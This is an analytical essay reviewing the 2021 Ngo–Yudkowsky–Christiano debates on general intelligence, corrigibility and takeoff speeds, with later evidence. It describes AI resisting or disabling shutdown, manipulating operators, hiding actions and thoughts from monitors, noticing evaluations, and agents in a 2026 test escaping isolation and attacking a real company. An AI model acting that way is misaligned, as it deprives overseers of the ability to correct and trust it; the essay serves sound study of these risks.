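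More seriously, the test does not measure everything Yudkowsky meant by "deep". A pocket calculator passes the test for multiplication, because it can multiply numbers that nobody has entered before, but it can't do anything outside arithmetic. Yudkowsky's deep problem-solving patterns work on many different problems, from chipping flint to proving theorems, and he thought they involve pursuing goals. Passing the test in physics would show that an AI understood physics, but not that it could run a company or deceive its operators.

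In his session with Ngo on 4 October, Yudkowsky said that science involves some very shallow steps, many of medium depth and a few very deep ones, and that it only works if all of them are available. Ngo asked which steps people would need to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky mentioned giving up generalizations that had governed earlier answers and even the earlier questions, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He thought the inventor would have to do this in unfamiliar fields, where simulating a billion practice examples would be impractical. He said that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could not invent new concepts or use them.

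Ngo found this fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump in ability, but it also made him expect general intelligence to take longer to arrive, which would give people more time to do interesting things with narrow systems.

They found it harder to agree on an experiment. Ngo suggested giving people at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook to study for a month, then comparing their answers to basic questions with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He thought a fair comparison would have people read about 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing their own. Even if a later model could match an economics professor, he would not count this as doing science if the model was repeating points from online. Ngo said he was not sure that most professors had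 ever come up with a good argument that none of their colleagues had already made. Yudkowsky's standard is reasonable for scientific discovery, but it left them with few tests that anyone could run in 2021.

### Ngo's case for separable skills

People who are good at science often also want power, but Ngo thought this was partly an accident of evolution. Human ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete for status, and taking over a tribe resembles taking over the world. Evolution did very little to make them good at science. Ngo concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's ability at science than one with equal ability at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed in a broad sense, but said Ngo would overestimate how far developers could push an AI's scientific ability before it also gained the ability to take over the world.

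Ngo also pointed out that the human genome is too small to pass on what parents know, so children have to learn about the world again. He argued that this made humans better at novel tasks and more agentic than they would have been if they had inherited more knowledge. Developers can copy a trained network with everything it has learned, so it may not be under the same pressure to generalize. Yudkowsky agreed about humans. Tallinn later commented that this difference might offer little protection, because developers already use methods that rely on a similar principle. One is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it cannot depend too much on any one of them.

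Ngo also argued that training is unlikely to build abilities that it does not reward. He imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be very good at finding patterns in the results, but forget what it was doing if somebody ran it for a week or a month. Ngo thought long-term memory was a specific skill, which this AI would never have needed. He said the same about self-modelling, which would include knowing that it is an AI and that people are training it. Almost every organism has some form of self-model, but he thought an AI was unlikely to acquire one without significant pressure from training.

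Yudkowsky replied that whether an AI needs a model of itself to do science is only one question. Another is whether developers might build an AI that is already close to modelling itself and could easily take the last step, especially if that helped even slightly with its tasks. An AI might therefore acquire a self-model even if it could do science without one. He also thought that a short attention span was a sensible precaution, but that it could fail if information about past events leaked into what the AI could still see.

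Ngo developed his case in a written statement on 25 September, arguing that there is a continuous range between memorizing patterns and general intelligence. He said that to memorize more patterns, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, which gradually gives it a model of the world. He admitted that his position deserved less credit because he had adopted it after seeing the GPT models. Yudkowsky answered that somebody could believe all this and still doubt that networks like GPT-3 would reach human depth. Earlier kinds of network had run into trouble memorizing deeper patterns, and he thought GPT-3's kind might too.

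The difference between humans and chimpanzees was Yudkowsky's main evidence that general intelligence requires a sharp change in how a mind works. Ngo doubted this because the two species have similar brains and separated fairly recently. He suggested that chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence, but that evolution had not directed it towards learning useful skills because they had no accumulating culture to learn from. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so later ones should not gain a similar jump in ability from it.

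Carl Shulman pointed out that other improvements might also produce jumps. For instance, a slightly lower error rate can make long chains of reasoning much more reliable. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a 100-step task without an error only about 0.6% of the time. This rises to 37% if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and to 90% at 99.9%. A system could therefore go from almost useless to fairly reliable on long tasks without any new kind of thinking.

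Beth Barnes also questioned the comparison with evolution. She thought that predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than doing science and surviving in a chimpanzee society do. If so, an AI that excelled at prediction could be closer to acting effectively than Ngo expected. Ngo replied that her point would not support Yudkowsky's position, which he took to be the much stronger claim that all these tasks are similar for anything with general intelligence. Barnes said she hadn't been defending Yudkowsky. Her more modest claim is harder for Ngo to answer, because it doesn't depend on there being a single core of intelligence.

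### The theorem prover

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement about mathematics. Ngo thought an AI trained to prove theorems could go far beyond human ability without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky said human mathematicians pursue goals all the time, proving smaller results on the way to larger ones. He thought an AI mathematician would probably need an outer program to direct its search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, but that this program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He therefore accepted that people might be able to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not agentic.

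His example was the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, which an AI might solve by practising against itself, memorizing a great many shallow patterns and searching very widely. He later said he would also be comfortable with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem, before the world ended.

However, Ngo imagined a theorem prover that understood mathematics more deeply than people do but might understand nothing else, while Yudkowsky imagined one that understood it less deeply and made up for this with memory and search. One could not tell from a correct proof alone which kind of machine had produced it.

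Yudkowsky considered other sciences more dangerous because they require hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model it. They also require experiments, and designing an experiment means searching for actions with informative consequences. Ngo thought these were matters of degree, since a scientist needs to affect the world much less than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the machinery for affecting the world matters more than how much an AI needs to affect it. His analogy was a 16th-century workshop that could make one mRNA vaccine, which would already have almost everything it needed to make many more.

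He thought an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider that other people had built and run would be more dangerous than a theorem prover, but perhaps less dangerous than an AI that planned experiments. As with theorems, he knew of no pivotal act that required only this ability.

### Soares's question about timing

Both men could therefore accept that useful, harmless systems were possible and still disagree about whether such systems would be useful enough in time. In the 14 September log of Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares asked whether "non-scary cognition" could end the period of greatest danger, and whether people might have a fairly long time to study such systems and learn to align the dangerous ones before those arrived.

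One can state this as a comparison of two levels of ability. Let *U* be the level at which AI becomes useful enough to remove the danger, and *D* the level at which its planning becomes dangerous. Ngo's hope requires *D* to be higher than *U*. If ability grows at a steady rate *g*, people have a period of

(*D* − *U*)/*g*

in which to use the safer systems. Yudkowsky expected *D* to be below *U*, or so close to it that the interval would not help. A single scale is a simplification, because an AI may be far ahead in mathematics and far behind in politics.

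How danger increases around *D* also matters. If it increases gradually, people will see mildly dangerous systems first and can learn from them. If it increases abruptly, as in a phase change, earlier systems may give little warning.

Soares returned to the question on 18 September, in notes that MIRI's index describes as an attempt to sharpen Ngo's critique. He contrasted two hypotheses. The first is that intelligence has a deeply general core that will be strategically important in practice. The second is that there is no such core, that the systems people build will not find it, or that they will find it only after the important events have happened. He wrote, on Ngo's behalf, that the success of deep learning seemed to favour the second. Yudkowsky's argument also had to cover the least capable AI that could make a difference, so he needed more than the claim that very intelligent systems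 are coherent.

Soares suspected that much of Yudkowsky's confidence came from imagining concrete ways to save the world and finding that they all required something close to a dangerous AI, and not only from the idea of consequentialism. Soares thought Ngo would reply that these scenarios were set in a world much like that of 2021, and that the real world might be very different when the time came. This makes *U* partly a political question, because a modest AI could be enough if governments were already cooperating.

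Yudkowsky was more specific about what changes inside a system when he answered Tallinn on 26 September. He began with a system that only repeats behaviour that has worked before. A more advanced one has enough imagination to find new ways to reach a result, using its model of the world. It may then plan further ahead, hide its actions from people once it understands how they will react, and eventually hide its thoughts from tools that can read them. Yudkowsky thought the sharpest changes were gaining imagination and going from hiding actions to hiding thoughts. He considered the step from planning far ahead to hiding actions almost trivial by comparison.

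Tallinn recognized this kind of imagination in existing programs that play games by looking ahead. Yudkowsky agreed that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns the rules of a game for itself, has it, but said MuZero does not generalize much, so imagination alone is not enough to make a system dangerous. He seems to have feared imagination combined with a broad model of the world that includes people. He allowed that this combination might not appear suddenly, and that there could be an extended period with strange, partly capable AGIs.

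### The forecasts and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Both men made forecasts about what AI would learn to do, usually with conditions.

| Forecast made in 2021 | Condition |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: enlarging GPT-3 will not produce true AGI | Developers add only more layers and more training |
| Yudkowsky: GPT-4 will not write reasonable, correct science papers, and GPT-5 largely won't either | GPT-5 has GPT-3's architecture, with more layers and training |
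| Yudkowsky: shallow methods probably won't write such papers within five years | The system has not learned deep patterns along the way |
| Ngo: AI will be superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while still far from AGI | None stated |
| Ngo: AI will not readily model itself or stay coherent over long periods | Its training does not significantly reward these abilities |
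| Ngo: he would be significantly less optimistic about separating reasoning from agency | Language models cannot reason until they have trained on tasks in complex environments |

Yudkowsky's forecast about enlarging GPT-3 never had a clean test, because developers also changed how they train models. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 first learn to predict text, as GPT-3 did, but developers then use reinforcement learning to train them to reason through problems and carry out tasks. This gives some support to his view that scale alone would not be enough. He had also thought that a dangerous AI would probably have a dial that makes it more capable, as MuZero does when it searches more deeply, and that GPT-3 had no such dial. Many newer models have something like one, since they do better when they reason for longer before answering. But developers achieved this by training the same broad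 family of networks differently, which counts somewhat against his suspicion that the GPT line would give way to systems that looked different.

The results in mathematics are impressive but very new. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI shared 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. When there is a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new.

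If most of the results are correct, Ngo's forecast about theorem proving will have done well. In October 2021 he had also predicted that mathematics, like Go, could be "done shallowly", although he expected it to need new techniques. The manuscripts cannot confirm this, because a proof does not show how deeply its author thinks. Nor do they refute Yudkowsky. He had accepted that theorem provers might become superhuman and agreed with Ngo that mathematics was probably shallower than science. (His bet with Christiano about the Mathematical Olympiad was about how soon AI would reach a particular standard.)

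The manuscripts appeared two days after Yudkowsky's five-year forecast for science papers expired. His forecast for GPT-4 held up, since that model did not produce a stream of correct papers by itself. GPT-5 did not meet his condition, because its developers had done more than add layers and the old kind of training. The five-year forecast is harder to judge. He had said that a system might write good papers because its shallow patterns had added up to deep ones, in which case he would not call it shallow. Unless someone can identify deep patterns without looking at the papers, that explanation can fit any success.

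Yudkowsky made a more testable claim in the same session. When Ngo asked how good at science an AI could become without much general intelligence, Yudkowsky suspected that the limit was below even a "village idiot". He thought GPT-3 was far below a person at the tenth percentile. AI models in 2026 do mathematics far beyond such a person's ability, so either Yudkowsky was wrong about the limit or these models have a good deal of general intelligence. If they do, networks descended from GPT-3 acquired it without the world ending, which fits Ngo's gradual range at least as well as it fits a sharp transition.

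Evidence about long-term coherence comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but said that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths in that range.

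By these figures, AI has become much better at long tasks, but developers have trained models on tasks with many steps, so the improvement may have depended on that training. Ngo expected such training to improve coherence, and Yudkowsky expected coherence to extend well beyond the lengths used in training. Deciding between them would require training a model only on short tasks and then testing it on long ones. METR also measures task length by how long humans take, and a model may finish a 16-hour task much sooner, so Ngo's example of an AI that loses track after a week or a month is still mostly untested.

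Self-modelling is a better test, and the evidence somewhat favours Yudkowsky. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI reported that a model's rate of evaluation awareness, or recognizing that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Developers have no obvious reason to reward a model for noticing tests, so this looks more like the accidental step Yudkowsky described than the result of deliberate training. He had also warned Tallinn that predicting human writing could bring such abilities sooner, because much of that writing is about people modelling other people.

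Ngo could reply that noticing a test is only a small part of having a self-model. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about AI and how people test it, and recognizing an artificial task may help them earn reward. If so, training did push models towards self-modelling, even if nobody intended it. But this makes his condition much harder to satisfy, because developers would have to avoid rewarding self-modelling by accident as well as on purpose.

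In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The red-car argument closely fits this case. Attacking a practice target takes largely the same skills as attacking a real company, so training a system to do one is likely to teach it to do the other. The agents also used those skills outside the test, in a way that appears to have helped with their assigned task. Yudkowsky had expected capable systems to find such routes around restrictions. But Ngo had not claimed that systems trained to act would be harmless. In his September statement, he wrote that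 most of his probability of catastrophe came from AGIs trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system pursues broad goals in a rich environment.

Ngo expected a disaster of that kind to be a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to build. He hoped that training on bounded tasks would change the situation before then. Yudkowsky thought environments would not be much of an obstacle, because setting a hard problem is usually easier than solving one. METR has found rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which suggests that a lack of suitable environments has not held developers back much so far.

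Ngo's remark about reinforcement learning has held up only in part. Language models could do some reasoning before developers trained them to act in complex environments, so the world he worried about has not quite come about. But reinforcement learning made them much better at reasoning, and developers now use it to train the same models to act. That weakens the comfort he took from GPT-3, though it does not show that reasoning requires agency. Yudkowsky had said on the first day that profitable tasks looked much more likely than theorem proving to lead to dangerous general abilities. Companies have had strong commercial reasons to build agents, and none has reported building the kind of scientist Ngo had in mind, which would surpass people in many fields after being trained only to understand the world and answer questions.

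## Obedience and shutdown: would a powerful planner accept correction

An AI that people cannot fully check in advance is much safer if they can stop it or change its goals when something goes wrong. Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its operators correct it, redirect it or shut it down. Yudkowsky thought corrigibility was "unnatural" for a powerful planner. Ngo thought developers might be able to train an AI to care about obedience much as people care about staying alive.

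### Obedience and paperclips

On 5 September, Ngo said that obedience was as plausible a rough goal for a mind as making paperclips. He imagined training an AI on a lot of data that roughly rewarded obedience, and expected this to give it a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes act against that instinct, but he thought a constraint that strong was a pretty good starting point.

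Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct for obedience as strong as the human instinct to maximize genetic fitness. He was being ironic, because evolution selected people for passing on their genes but gave them no such instinct, and he expected training for obedience to go wrong in the same way. Ngo answered that human ancestors could not understand the concept of genetic fitness, so it made sense that evolution had not pointed them directly at it. His reply is reasonable, since an AI that has learned from human writing will have some concept of obedience. But the AI could have that concept without caring about it, and Ngo himself named a likely substitute, doing whatever makes people give a high rating. An AI with that aim would seem obedient until it found a way to get high ratings for work that its supervisors would have rejected if they had understood it.

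Yudkowsky also thought paperclips would be a much easier goal to train than obedience, even if developers could instil simple desires exactly. When Ngo asked why, he first argued that a rule book needs a vast number of entries to match what a planner does with one simple goal. For example, if a warehouse robot's correct action depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether an aisle is blocked, a rule book covering every combination needs 2²⁰ entries, or more than a million. A robot that knows where a parcel should go and can plan a route needs none of them. Yudkowsky suggested people write rule books anyway because they do not trust officials to reason honestly about how to reach a goal.

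Ngo had by then narrowed his claim about deontology to a question: why should high-level goals about results be more natural than high-level goals about conduct? The rule book leaves that question open. "Do what your operators ask" is about as short as "make paperclips", and an AI could use all its planning ability to carry it out. Tallinn pointed out that rule-followers are easier to trust. Ngo agreed that this is a reason to want such an AI, but it is no reason to expect that training will produce one.

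Yudkowsky proposed that he and Ngo resume by discussing why obedience is unnatural compared with paperclips. On 8 September Ngo suggested starting with search instead, so they never fully debated the comparison. Soares came closest to making the missing argument a few days later.

### The laser

Soares compared a plan whose actions all support each other to a laser, whose beam is powerful because its light waves are in step. If the beam has to hit a small, distant target in all sorts of conditions, something has to refocus it in fog and redirect it when mirrors are in the way. He thought any powerful plan must contain similar course corrections.

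Shutting down the AI that is carrying out a plan stops the plan, and changing the AI's goals redirects it toward a different target. Either intervention keeps the plan from reaching its original target, as any other disturbance might. The operators therefore need a plan that corrects for everything that might throw it off course except their own interventions. Soares called such a plan "a very unnatural sort of object". MIRI uses his passage in its index to summarize why corrigibility is hard to combine with consequentialism.

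Yudkowsky called it a good analogy and said it showed why corrigibility is "moderately strongly contrary" to a generator of powerful plans, not merely a separate feature that somebody has to remember to add. Soares had allowed that a person who really understood minds could build one whose plans always fail in one chosen respect, but he did not expect ordinary training to produce such a mind.

The analogy has a hidden premise, that the AI scores a plan only by where it ends up. A small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory that makes 100 boxes in a full day. Its operators are as likely as not to press a stop button at noon, in which case it makes only 40. If the AI leaves the button alone, it can expect

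0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 boxes.

If the AI spends a little time in the morning disabling the shutdown button, and makes one less box as a result, it will make 99. An AI whose only goal is to make as many boxes as possible will disable the button. It doesn't need to fear being switched off to do this, and the operators' reason for wanting to stop it makes no difference. If they smelled smoke, the fire would matter to the AI only if it affected the number of boxes.

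### Preferences about the future and other preferences

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) questions this premise. Byrnes separates preferences about future states from all other preferences. An AI that only has preferences about future states chooses between courses of action by comparing what the world will be like afterwards, usually much later. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way.

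Byrnes illustrates the difference with two phrases. "The humans will ultimately wind up in control" describes a future state, which an AI could bring about by taking all power now and returning it later. "The humans will remain in control" rules that out. He thinks people often care about how events unfold, as the second phrase does. Wanting to go to a football game, for example, includes wanting the trip, the company and the match, which can't be reduced to a ranking of how the world should look the next day.

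He sketched an AI that rates each possible plan twice, once for how well it fits the idea that there will be lots of paperclips, and once for how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It then combines the ratings, perhaps as a weighted average. If the factory AI rates control out of 100 and gives both numbers equal weight, its options might look like this:

| Plan | Expected boxes | Rating for human control | Average |
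|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 70 | 95 | 82.5 |
| Disable the button | 99 | 5 | 52 |
| Mislead the operators so that they don't press it | 98 | 15 | 56.5 |

This AI plans ahead and cares about paperclips, but it does not interfere with the shutdown button, so the laser analogy does not apply to every planner. Byrnes also thought such an AI would not deliberately remove its own concern for human control, because it would rate a plan to do so low on control.

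His position lies between those of the two main speakers. He agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI with no preferences about the future would be too weak to do original research or invent important technologies. But he thinks an AI with preferences about the future could have other preferences too, as people do, and he admits that it would make fewer paperclips than an AI that cared only about paperclips.

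The hardest part is the column of ratings for control, which the AI has to produce from a learned concept. Suppose it finds a plan to hand the stop button to a "safety committee" of programs it writes itself. If its concept of control was formed from ordinary cases, it might mistakenly rate this plan at 90. With 98 boxes, the plan would average 94 and beat all the others. The harder the AI searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that its concept misjudges. Byrnes recognized this as a hard and open question. He suggested that the AI might notice when the associations that make up a concept begin to conflict, and then lower the plan's rating or ask a person.

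A reader objected that a preference for histories in which people press the switch and the AI turns off requires only that the two events go together, so the AI could satisfy it by manipulating people into pressing or not pressing. People want the AI to turn off *because* they pressed the switch, and to be ready to do so even if they never press it. The reader therefore thought that corrigibility depends on what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Byrnes replied that one could give a low score to any history that contains manipulation. That works only if the AI can recognize manipulation, which again depends on how good its concepts are.

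### The shutdown button

Another reader of Byrnes pointed out that earlier researchers had not limited themselves to preferences over future states. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, uses a simple model in which an AI acts, observes whether someone has pressed a button, and acts again. The reader noted that the AI's utility function ranks all three steps together, so it ranks complete histories. Soares and his coauthors still could not find a utility function that did everything they wanted.

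According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the requirements included shutting down when someone presses the button, neither preventing nor causing the press, making sure that any agents the AI creates are also corrigible, and otherwise pursuing some ordinary goal. The factory example shows why these are hard to meet together. If the AI gets a bonus worth 80 boxes for stopping when the operators press the button, a day with a press is worth 40 + 80 = 120 boxes, more than the 100 for a day without one. The AI then has a reason to get the operators to press the button, perhaps by starting a small fire.

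A bonus of exactly 60 makes both days worth 100. The AI then gains nothing by preventing or provoking the press, and would only lose a box by disabling the button. This is roughly the idea behind Armstrong's "indifference" method. But if the button breaks overnight, an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses it has no reason to give up a box to repair it. Byrnes mentions this defect and considers the method real progress but not a complete solution.

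Yudkowsky thought people might see why corrigibility is unnatural only by working through many such attempts. He included one associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the AI is uncertain what people want. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If people know whether the plan is good and can stop it if it's bad, letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the AI has a reason to let them have an off switch. But once it has learned enough to be sure the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by deferring to them. If they then reach for the switch by mistake, it has a reason to stop them. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the argument works only for an AI that is already trying to serve human preferences, which nobody knows how to ensure.

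In September 2021, Yudkowsky described a workshop where participants spent several days inventing increasingly complicated systems that would allow a shutdown without steering people into ordering one. Other participants found a flaw in every proposal. He said people outside MIRI occasionally published solutions, but MIRI had already considered and dismissed them because they would not work for powerful agents. In November he gave a mocking example of a system that learned only from situations it had been in. Its designers left shutdowns out of its training, so it never learned to avoid them. It also couldn't imagine anything it had not experienced, so its good behaviour is little evidence that an AI with that ability would behave well.

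Capable people at the workshop wanted a solution and did not find one, which is evidence that the problem is hard and weaker evidence that no solution exists. Yudkowsky did not list the proposals in the log, so readers cannot check whether they included anything like Byrnes's. One critic guessed that MIRI had tried almost exactly what Byrnes suggested, only more concretely. The critic urged Byrnes to formalize "the humans remain in control" mathematically for a toy world, because others must work out what a vague proposal means before they can look for its flaws. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalize such concepts, although human brains obviously use them. He said his post was a rebuttal to the claim that this line of research is doomed, not a plan he knew would work. He added that he had become somewhat more sceptical of the approach since writing about it at more length in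 2023.

His later post, *Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard*, discusses another argument, that an AI with mixed preferences will come to care only about outcomes as it reflects on itself. Similarly, a person's ambition may give her a reason to look for exceptions to a scruple, while the scruple gives her no similar reason to work against the ambition. If the same thing happens in an AI, its concern for human control might gradually weaken without any single plan to remove it. However, people sometimes protect their scruples deliberately, for example by avoiding temptation, and an AI that cared about remaining obedient could do the same. Neither side has shown which tendency would be stronger.

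One commenter on that post doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed that all superintelligent AIs would care only about future outcomes, and thought he might accept that mixed preferences are possible. If so, Byrnes had refuted a premise the laser analogy depends on, but Yudkowsky may not have held that premise.

### Proposals since 2021

Later work has made it clearer which kinds of score conflict with shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines an argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. The rooms lead to further options, but shutdown does not. If the agent could end up in any of five states, including shutdown, and each is equally likely to be the one it values most, it will avoid shutdown in four cases out of five. This supports Yudkowsky's view of what happens by default. But the result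 is about goals in general, and developers who train for obedience are not choosing a goal at random. Allowing goals about whole histories doesn't help unless the score favours obedience in particular. A reader of Byrnes noted that, according to Turner, such goals lead to even more power-seeking on average.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general result, that no single reward function meets all five of the 2015 criteria throughout a certain class of problems. In these problems, an agent maximizes a single stream of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. One action shuts the agent down, after which it receives nothing. Another lets it tamper with its rewards and replace them permanently with a constant more than twice as large as any reward the task can give. If a task gives a reward of 1 per step and each step counts for 90% as much as the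 one before, carrying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while shutting down is worth 0. The theorem leaves open whether an agent that keeps separate scores for safety and for its task could do better, so it is more a reason to try designs like Byrnes's than a proof that they must fail.

Elliott Thornley, who argued that agents without a utility function need not be wasteful, has used the same gap in their preferences to approach the shutdown problem. In his proposal, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses, an agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. The factory AI would prefer 100 boxes to 99 in a full day, and 40 to 39 in half a day, but would have no preference between a full day and half a day. If it disabled the button, it would make one fewer box and gain only a longer day, which it does not value. Researchers have tried training agents to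 be neutral in this way in gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. These experiments can show that training can produce the right pattern of choices, but Yudkowsky's complaint about systems without imagination also applies to them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a change that developers could make to any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates. If that works, developers would not have to solve the problem of human values first. They would still need a way to give a trained AI the goal they had designed, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised with his question about genetic fitness.

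These proposals differ in what they require, so a design could solve the shutdown problem as one paper defines it but not as another does. Besides shutdown, the 2015 paper called for an AI that avoids deceiving its operators and repairs broken safety measures. Thornley asks only that the AI shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because its author does not assume it is bad for an AI to encourage a shutdown when the AI's own actions would lead to a catastrophe.

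Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, which is close to Ngo's original suggestion. The AI would then have no other goal that could give it a reason to resist. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms largely agreed with MIRI's pessimism but thought this approach was worth testing. Essentially no one had run experiments on it at that time. A single goal would avoid the competition between motives that worried Byrnes's critics, but developers would still have to train the right concept of corrigibility.

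### Definition or forecast

The elimination test restates Yudkowsky's claim without the words "corrigible", "unnatural" or "consequentialist". Suppose an AI ranks plans only by their final result, a shutdown would make the result it favors less likely, and preventing the shutdown takes little effort. The AI will then rank plans that prevent the shutdown higher. This part of the claim follows from the description of the AI, and Ngo and Byrnes could both accept it. Defining "consequentialist" to mean only such an AI makes the conflict with shutdown true by definition, but doesn't show that anyone will build one.

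Another part of the claim is that nobody knows how to write a score that would keep an AI open to correction no matter how hard it searched. This is a mathematical and engineering problem that a good enough proposal could solve. Published work so far contains partial solutions and a proof that rules out one broad family of designs.

The rest is a forecast that training an AI to be powerful enough to matter will make it care mostly about distant results, or will leave its concern for obedience too weak or too distorted to survive. Yudkowsky worded it as a forecast when he spoke of a "stronger default". MIRI's later restatement, *Why Corrigibility Is Hard and Important*, says in a heading that intelligence "(usually)" implies incorrigibility, a qualification that would make no sense if the claim were true by definition. The forecast also depends on how capable the AI is. *How human-like do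 safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that people do not need to build AIs with long-term goals that would be safe to optimize extremely hard. It expresses less worry than Yudkowsky and Soares about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. Ngo also had such systems in mind.

Researchers can now test a small part of this forecast. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of AI agents at work into tests of whether they halt when they receive a verified shutdown request, and examines the reasons they give if they don't. It cites a finding by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish that unfinished tasks lead some of the most advanced language models to resist shutdown. This resembles the factory AI, which disabled the button because stopping would have left it with fewer boxes. But a model may also carry on because it gives too much weight to an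 earlier instruction to finish the task, which would be a fault in how it obeys rather than a sign that it pursues distant results. Verifying the request rules out the possibility that the model doubted it was genuine. The model's stated reasons may help to distinguish between the remaining explanations, although they may not be accurate.

A critic of MIRI's restatement complained that pessimists count every hard-to-steer AI as confirmation, but do not become less confident when the cause turns out to be something else that is easy to fix. To avoid this, pessimists would have to say beforehand what they expect. Yudkowsky's forecast should seem less likely if developers can remove resistance to correction with clearer instructions or a little training, and it stays away as models become better at long-term planning, but more likely if the resistance keeps coming back in more capable models,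 especially when they could prevent a shutdown unnoticed.

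## Christiano's disagreement: gradual progress and the bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano shared much of Yudkowsky's fear of powerful AI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the first agreement he lists is that such systems have a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". Doing this deliberately requires a goal, so Christiano was not relying on AI that plans without having goals. He mainly disagreed with Yudkowsky about how abruptly dangerous systems would arrive, and how much change weaker systems would have brought to the world by then.

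Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021 hardly touches on what consequentialism means. In the log, *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), he came closest to rejecting one of Yudkowsky's concepts late that night, after Yudkowsky suggested that the AI that ends the world might be the first to reach "the real core of generality". Christiano answered that he did not believe any model of that kind and thought they were "bonkers". He added that he would love to bet on it, so he was treating the core as part of a forecast.

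### Slow takeoff

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from being one technology among many to transforming the world. Christiano (2018) proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. The economy would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years and 100% to double in one, compared with the 3–4% that Christiano gave as the rate in 2021.

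The word "slow" can mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that Mount Everest's slope is gradual at every point but still dangerous to ski down. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems transform the world before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they may expect less from AI in the next few years than Yudkowsky did.

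Christiano argued that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have very powerful AI. His argument was partly about investment. If a company can raise $2 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising $1 billion to train one that could only transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. He therefore expected competitors to try each stage as soon as it became profitable.

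He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. At some point, AI will make the whole field of AI research twice as productive. It might take six months to double the pace again, and then three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they add up to

12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months.

Real research would run into limits before completing an infinite series, but the sum shows how fast a "slow" takeoff could be. Christiano argued that people would see the early doublings. If one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, he said, then years earlier another could have done it in a month, and that one would have taken off first.

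### Precursors without proportionate effects

Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that the precursors' effects must be proportional to the invention's. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if each leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and about 22 billion if each leads to 1.001. Someone who saw only the first reactor would get little warning of the second, even though the two designs might be almost identical.

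He thought an AI's incentives could also change abruptly. A system that could hide 95% of what its actions meant would avoid doing anything suspicious, because its operators might catch it. Once it was very certain it could hide everything, it would act. Its operators would see a sudden change, even though its ability to deceive might have grown smoothly.

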